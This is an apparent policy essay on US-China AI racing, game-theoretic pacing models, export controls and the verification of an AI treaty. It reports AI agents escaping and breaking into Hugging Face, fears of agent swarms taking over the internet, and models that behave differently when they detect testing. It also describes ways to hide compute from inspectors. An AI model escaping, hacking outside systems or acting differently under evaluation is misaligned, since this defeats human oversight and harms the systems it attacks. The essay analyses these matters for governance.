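With *h* = 2, a lone racer gets only 3, so the state would rather pace if the other does. It would still rather race if the other races. Its choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the other will pace. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is better when

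4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3.

For other values of *h* the threshold is 2/(1 + *h*). If *h* = 3, the threshold is 1/2, so a state only needs to think the other is more likely than not to pace. If *h* = 1, the two choices are merely equal even when a state is certain that the other will pace.

If one state has *h* = 0 and the other has *h* = 2, the unafraid state races. The fearful one expects this and also races, because racing then gives it 2 and holding back gives it 0. Two fearful states can also end up racing if both have *h* = 2 but each wrongly thinks the other has *h* = 0. To avoid a race, each side must therefore fear the danger and believe that the other does too.

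Costly signals help with the second condition. In the earlier example of a burdensome safety rule, an observer first put the chance that a government feared loss of control at 50%. That is below two-thirds, so an observer with *h* = 2 would race even if every fearful government paced. After the government adopted the rule, the observer's estimate rose to about 86%, which is high enough for the observer to pace if more than 78% of fearful governments would then do the same.

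The example keeps the value of a mutual race at 2 however large *h* is. If a state with *h* = 2 expected its own haste to cause the same extra harm in a mutual race, racing would give it 0 there too, and it would lose nothing by slowing down alone. But slowing down alone gives little protection if an agent that escapes from the rival's laboratory can do as much damage as one that escapes from the state's own.

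### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

A developer can also race while taking some precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

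A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

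Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Giving up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

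When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead. Its level of safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks.

Setting *µ* = 1 in the three formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
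|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

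This is consistent with the two-state example, in which it helped each state to know what the other feared. The harm here comes from knowing what the others can build. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, since an inspector who checks whether a laboratory is keeping its promises will also learn how advanced it is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

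The United States and China are closest to the case of full knowledge, because independent testers publish scores for both countries' models within days. In that case, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, which is an argument for American chip controls. But controls may also raise enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, it falls to 0.5.

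The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. All its teams have the same enmity and agree about the danger, so it can't represent a race between a state that fears runaway AI and one that doesn't. It has a single finish line, while real companies overtake each other every few weeks and learn from each other's releases. Safety always slows teams down in the model, although real customers may prefer an agent that reliably does what they ask. The model also leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams could use to escape the equilibrium, along with joint projects and shared discoveries that reduce enmity.

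### Calls for pacing in 2026

Employees of the leading American AI companies described the same problem in an open letter on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171.

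One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two states lack common knowledge of their fear if both are afraid but each thinks the other is not. The letter probably did more to create common knowledge among American companies than between the US and Chinese governments.

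"Pacing" is vaguer than "pausing". The forecaster Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good way to deal with the danger. A reader can accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, because it also depends on what other countries do.

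Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than the letter. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet.

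Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its next ones. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

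Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period and postpone a large training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of the effects from the AI Futures Project, the American AI forecasting group where Lifland works. By these estimates, the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These steps are a real sacrifice for a company in a close contest, but a foreign government can learn little from delays this small, and they don't commit the US government to anything.

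The essays drew objections from opposite directions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed regulation but argued that Anthropic should not set the pace for everyone, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's view that whoever wins the AI race wins. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

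Lifland thinks the plan is far too weak. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is much longer than the American lead, he thinks it requires a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume only if China refuses a deal. The sacrifice would make the signal more credible, but the pause would also be a gamble, because in the two-state example a state that slows down alone gets nothing if the other misreads or ignores the signal.

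### "If we slow down, China will overtake us"

The most common American answer to calls for pacing is that the United States must preserve its lead. In September Trump said he wanted to do so "because whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts a milder version. He argued in an essay that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026).

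The argument against an American slowdown holds only if three premises are all true: China will not slow down, it can catch up before the American slowdown ends, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of an accident from rushing.

Beijing criticised Amodei's September essay, but this may not mean that China would refuse to slow down, because the essay did not offer China equal restraint. It asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, replied that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

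It is unknown how Beijing would respond to a more balanced offer. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that it will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That does not rule out other deals. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, as saying there is "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, a campaign group with one of the most extreme positions in the debate, asks mainly for a treaty that China would sign too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes. So there is good evidence that China would not slow down alone, but little about whether it would do so together with the United States.

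Whether China could catch up in time depends on how long the slowdown lasts. By Raschka's measure, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind. Lifland's group estimates that a 60 to 90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than that gap. The same waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which is longer than the gap. A slowdown of several years would exceed any published estimate of the gap.

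The United States has a larger lead in computing power than in test scores. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that proposed safety rules would reduce it by only 1% or 2%. That is a good answer to the claim that mandatory testing would lose the race, but it applies less to pacing, which is meant to take more time. Chip exports probably matter more than safety rules. As Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes the same argument, export policy could change the American advantage from 30 times to 1.7 times.

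*America First*, an essay in an American newsletter, suggests that pacing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but calls this speculation. The guess is reasonable because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, and if it is right, they would take longer to catch up than the present gap implies. The effect would have a limit, though, because China has many good engineers who can do original research without a leader to copy.

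The last premise compares two dangers. Suppose that slowing down lowers the probability of a disaster by *r* and raises the probability of a Chinese lead by *q*. Let *D* be the loss from a disaster and *L* the loss from a Chinese lead. Slowing down is worthwhile if

*rD* > *qL*.

One safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Suppose that estimate is right, that slowing down would remove a fifth of the risk, and that a disaster would be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Slowing down would then reduce the risk by 2 percentage points (*r*), and would be worthwhile unless it made a Chinese lead more than 20 points likelier. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is a hundred times smaller would accept an increase of only 0.2 points. People who agree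 about China can therefore still disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

Amodei says *L* is large because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones. The Future of Life Institute's grades lend some support to the first reason, since the leading American developers did better than the Chinese ones on risk assessment, but the best-known escape of 2026 began at an American company.

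Bauschard disputes the second reason because drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, none of which a high test score provides. He also argues that the essay contradicts itself, since Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey the state that built them. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. This danger of racing belongs on the side of the inequality that favours slowing down.

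The premise that a Chinese lead would be worse than an accident is therefore the least certain of the three, and the argument depends on it most. Some of its promoters stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". Companies that hope for government contracts and light regulation benefit when officials believe the premise, though it could still be true.

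### The Chinese counterpart

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a similar argument in a September 2026 blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to match his skill at optimising low-level code within six months to a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would develop their models anyway, which would end his career just the same. He writes that when everyone is so determined to destroy themselves, he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

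Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that Zhang calls abhorrent. His remedy is powerful, cheap and open models. His argument has much the same structure as the American one, which is that the others will not stop and that their victory would be worse than the race. But the danger he describes is a few companies holding all the power, not a machine that nobody controls. Open models address that concentration of power but may increase the risk of losing control of AI.

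The official argument is about states. The *Global Times* editorial against Amodei said that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". On this view, the danger is a reason for China to stay at the frontier. China is also behind the United States. An American slowdown would reduce the American lead, but a Chinese slowdown could leave China permanently behind, so Beijing has less reason to accept an agreement that freezes both sides where they are.

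Zhang's most important observation is that political analysts in Beijing often miss how sincere American executives are when they warn about AI, because they look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls. Many Chinese technologists now see anti-Chinese ideology behind the warnings. In terms of the two-state example, these observers assume that the Americans have *h* = 0. American sceptics who regard Xi's warnings as a tactic make the same assumption about China. If both assumptions are wrong, the two sides will race even though both are afraid, while each waits for evidence of the other's fear.

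### Export controls on both sides

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the purpose as slowing China while American companies pursue AGI. Anthropic strongly supports these restrictions, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that computing power is their main advantage. Its representative, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2026, Amodei said China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

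Critics of strict export controls say the controls encourage China to develop its own chips, which may one day be better than American ones. They would rather sell American technology so widely that it becomes the world's standard, as CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains. If the critics are right, controls lengthen the American lead now but shorten it later, and they also end China's dependence on American technology, which Washington could use in negotiations.

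In November 2026, less than two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI, the United States announced further curbs on AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the curbs as one of several tests of the improved relationship. A government can hold safety talks and restrict chips without contradiction, but the other side has to decide which of the two shows that government's real aims.

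China had proposed controls of its own on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

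The Chinese draft is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because a government that only wanted to keep its know-how at home would write much the same rules. The American chip controls are weak evidence for the same reason. Neither set of rules limits what a domestic laboratory may train. The Chinese draft could still help in a later deal, because it would give Beijing a legal way to stop a company from sending a dangerous model abroad.

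Export controls can encourage China to pace if they depend on whether it does. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a mutual deal. Suppose the controls would take 2 points off China's payoff from racing in the earlier example. Racing alone would then be worth 3 and a mutual race 0, so even a Chinese government with no fear of runaway AI would lose nothing by pacing. But this works only if Washington lifts the controls when China paces. If they stay in force regardless, they take 2 points off pacing as well, and China's best choice doesn't change.

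### Third countries and open-weight models

Whether a deal between two states holds also depends on what other states do. Suppose a third state joins the earlier example, and a pacer gets 0 if either of the others races. To pace, a state with *h* = 2 now needs a probability above two-thirds that both others will pace. If the other two decide independently and are equally likely to pace, each must be more than about 82% likely to do so. If each is only two-thirds likely to pace, which was the threshold with two states, the chance that both will is about 44%.

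For now, the United States and China could probably slow the development of frontier AI by themselves, because their companies make all the leading models. The United States also has influence over possible rivals, because the Gulf states' data centres run on chips that need American licences. But slowing down would gradually weaken the two countries' position. If both paused for a year, a country a year behind could catch up. It would then have to join the agreement or keep advancing alone.

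Open-weight models make it easier for followers to catch up. A laboratory in another country can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and continue training it instead of repeating Moonshot's work. A deal also cannot withdraw models that are already public, so anyone with enough hardware could still do at least what the best open-weight model allows. The Chinese and American governments would therefore have to agree on publication as well as training. A Chinese promise not to train models above a certain capability would be worth less if Chinese companies kept releasing everything up to that limit, and any limits on releases would have to apply to American developers too.

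Commercial rivalry makes an agreement on publishing models harder. Chinese companies use open models to win customers in the United States and elsewhere. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by calling for more American open-source models, ABC News reported. Each side now has a reason to publish strong models, as well as train them, because the other does. Smaller states that rely on downloaded models may also resist a limit on open weights.

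## How states could check that an agreement is kept

A government that worries it is developing AI too quickly will slow down only if it thinks its rival probably will too. Inspections could give it that confidence, but what inspectors must show depends on the agreement. Under a limit on training, they must show that nobody in the country carried out a large training run. Under a duty to test, they must show that the model a company released is the one it tested. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, they must show that a drone cannot fire without human involvement, even though a drone that can may look identical.

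### A draft treaty with a limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for MIRI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 dates from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council in which each has a veto.

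The limit is very strict. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it, and those models would stay in use. Other drafts allow more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that the four with a fixed ceiling set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

To check any such limit, inspectors have to confirm both that known data centres do only what their operators declare and that nobody is running a hidden one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

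### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so monitors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan could take part without signing a treaty, as it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

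Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Huawei's chips matter less for now, since Epoch expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

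A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, favours this method, supplemented by physical inspections, but warns of significant shortcomings. For example, a smuggler can keep a chip offline, although its failure to reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

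The method reveals little beyond a chip's location, and parts of it already exist. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia's trade association called that potentially infeasible, but company representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). These measures all serve American export controls, whereas a treaty would need a system that China could also use to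 check chips in the United States.

### Finding data centres

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one study, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a hotel's.

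Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single study. The study also tested whether a program could recognise a data centre in a picture, which is easier than finding one in a large country. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public catalogue, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may escape notice, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, since they have sharper images and secret sources.

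Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Power records also require the cooperation of a country's utilities, whereas satellites can observe a country without its permission and expose few of its secrets.

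A determined state could try to hide a data centre in a mine or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels it would need, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain than undersea ones.

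### How long a hidden site would need

The time *t* that a site needs to reach a training limit *L* is

*t* = *L* / (*Nr*),

where *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of useful operations each performs per second. Scher and colleagues assume that *r* is about 10¹⁵ for an H100. That is 2.5 times the rate used above for India's processors, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster. The table applies their rate to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ and to South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

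| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Power lines and cooling plant, very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Large cooling equipment, unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Cooling like that of an ordinary commercial building |
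| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years | A single 12-metre container |

A stricter limit is safer if everyone keeps it, but much harder to check. To break a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a few months, a state would need at least 10,000 chips and a site that satellites would probably notice. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks with only 1,000 chips, a thousandth of the number that may be unaccounted for.

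Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The site could pass 10²⁴ operations in about an hour and a half and 10²⁶ in six days.

Hidden sites will become easier to build as computing capacity needs less power and training needs less computation. Epoch projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, so each unit of capacity will need little more than a third of today's power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Their draft therefore restricts research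 into more efficient training as well as training itself.

### Recording what the chips do

To find out what a known data centre is computing, inspectors could compare its operator's declarations with independent records:

1. The operator declares each job, including its code and data, and hands over a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the declaration later.
2. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips, and meters measure the power used.
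3. Inspectors pick pieces of the declared work at random, run them again on a small set of computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
4. They check that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done.

For the third step, inspectors need to rerun only a random sample of the pieces. If an operator has falsified 5% of the pieces and inspectors rerun 60 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sampling works only if the records are complete and nobody can predict which pieces the inspectors will choose.

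Rounding errors used to make it harder to check a job by running it again. Chips do arithmetic quickly and at low precision, so two runs of the same job can differ slightly. A cheat could blame a mismatch on these differences or hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector who knows a short list of details about the set-up can exactly reproduce the results of current software for running models.

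Recording also puts the most valuable secrets at risk, including a model's weights, its training methods and customers' data. Rerunning the work in a sealed, jointly guarded room would reduce that risk, but each side may distrust a processor the other designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's network traffic, in a way both sides can accept, for later checks. The device is only a schematic design so far.

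A cruder method is to join the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not train a large one. New methods of training over slow connections would make this restriction ineffective, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research on them.

None of the technical systems is ready to verify compliance with a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the devices and the security features inside chips until researchers solve a long list of problems. But *Verification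 for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Inspections on site

Inspectors can do some of this work until the devices are ready. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector can see at once that a building is full of servers, count them, seal the doors and confirm that machines are switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, especially with AI-generated pictures.

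Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside data centres, and every training run above 10²² operations would need their written approval. They could not take away any data, but they would see training code that companies now hide even from their own allies. No international body carries out such inspections today.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, at most 20 a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council had approved the inspection. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft otherwise follows here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A government that vetoed an inspection would still give the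 other side reason to think it was cheating.

Challenge inspections would also be too slow for the largest sites. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than the 24 hours allowed for access, so large clusters need continuous monitoring. Challenge inspections are more useful against a site of 100 chips, which would need months to finish the same run.

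### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The MIRI draft would create anonymous reporting channels, void contract terms that forbid such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellite images would not show, such as forbidden research by a few people with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could also interview many of them.

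Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to introduce, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government can hinder whistleblowers by dividing a project so that few people understand it, choosing loyal staff and threatening their relatives. Insiders may also reveal military or commercial secrets along with the violation. The nearest scheme so far, again aimed at smuggling, is the US Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (Senator Warner's office, 2026), but it still needed the House's approval.

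### Checking that a company tested its model

A duty to test a model before release is easier to check in one respect, because the company wants people to know the model exists. But the company could have a cautious version tested and then sell a different one. To prevent this, testers could take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, run agreed tests, and later regenerate a sample of the answers customers receive to confirm that they came from the same weights. The repeatable results described above would make that comparison possible without publishing the model.

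Open-weight models are simpler for other states to test. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 themselves, and Chinese scientists can do the same with any American model whose weights are public. For closed models, one government would have to give another's testers access or trust a neutral laboratory to run the tests. The tests are also sensitive, because a question that reveals whether a model can help make a biological weapon also reveals what the tester knows about such weapons.

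Even an honest test can miss the danger, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A test also does not show what the model did earlier inside the laboratory. Baker and colleagues add that a country can comply fully with a technical rule that still fails to prevent the harm. There is also no obvious pair of institutions to run shared tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has a body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

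Governments could promise to report incidents that happen after testing, such as an agent escaping, copying itself or breaking into outside computers. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, calls for an early-warning system like those for diseases, because most AI risks are not confined to a few states with known arsenals. He considers the incident channel that Washington proposed to Beijing in September too limited for this.

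A country that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding them. Outsiders can sometimes tell which. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An escaped agent may leave traces on its victims' computers, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but outsiders have no such evidence of an incident that stays inside one laboratory.

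### Why weapons are harder to check

A drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer might use software to find a vehicle, send the picture to an operator and wait for a signal before attacking. An engineer can remove the wait by changing one instruction. The camera, radio, computer and explosive would stay the same, and the operator's screen might too, so neither counting the drones nor X-raying them would reveal the change.

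Reading the software would help only until someone replaced it. An army could show inspectors one version and load another after they left. Some drones might also ask for approval while the radio works but attack without approval when the enemy jams the signal. An inspector who watched a demonstration without jamming would only see the drone ask for approval. Armies also have good reasons to keep the code secret, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises targets can learn to fool it.

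The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep sealed electronic records showing that a person had approved each attack, and hand them over if a treaty body asked. The records could expose a state that tampered with them, but not one that never installed a recorder. A physical switch that only an operator's signal can close would be easier to inspect, but an army at war could bypass it. Even the Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Russian drones could not tell from the hardware how often the software had chosen the target.

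*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A treaty on autonomous weapons, the subject of the 2026 talks in Geneva, could still set a standard and discourage exports or open use. But its members would be much less sure that others were complying than they could be with rules for data centres.

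### Nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for verifying AI agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Inspectors can do this because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, measurable and expensive to produce. AI chips are similar in most of these respects.

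Inspections of declared nuclear sites can miss secret work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at places they had visited regularly. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared material in countries that accept those powers. Foreign intelligence later helped it uncover undeclared work in Iran. Inspectors did detect a discrepancy in North Korea's declarations, but they could not stop the country from leaving the treaty and building a bomb.

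The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of its three main sponsors, but soon after signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, revealed the scale of the programme after he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

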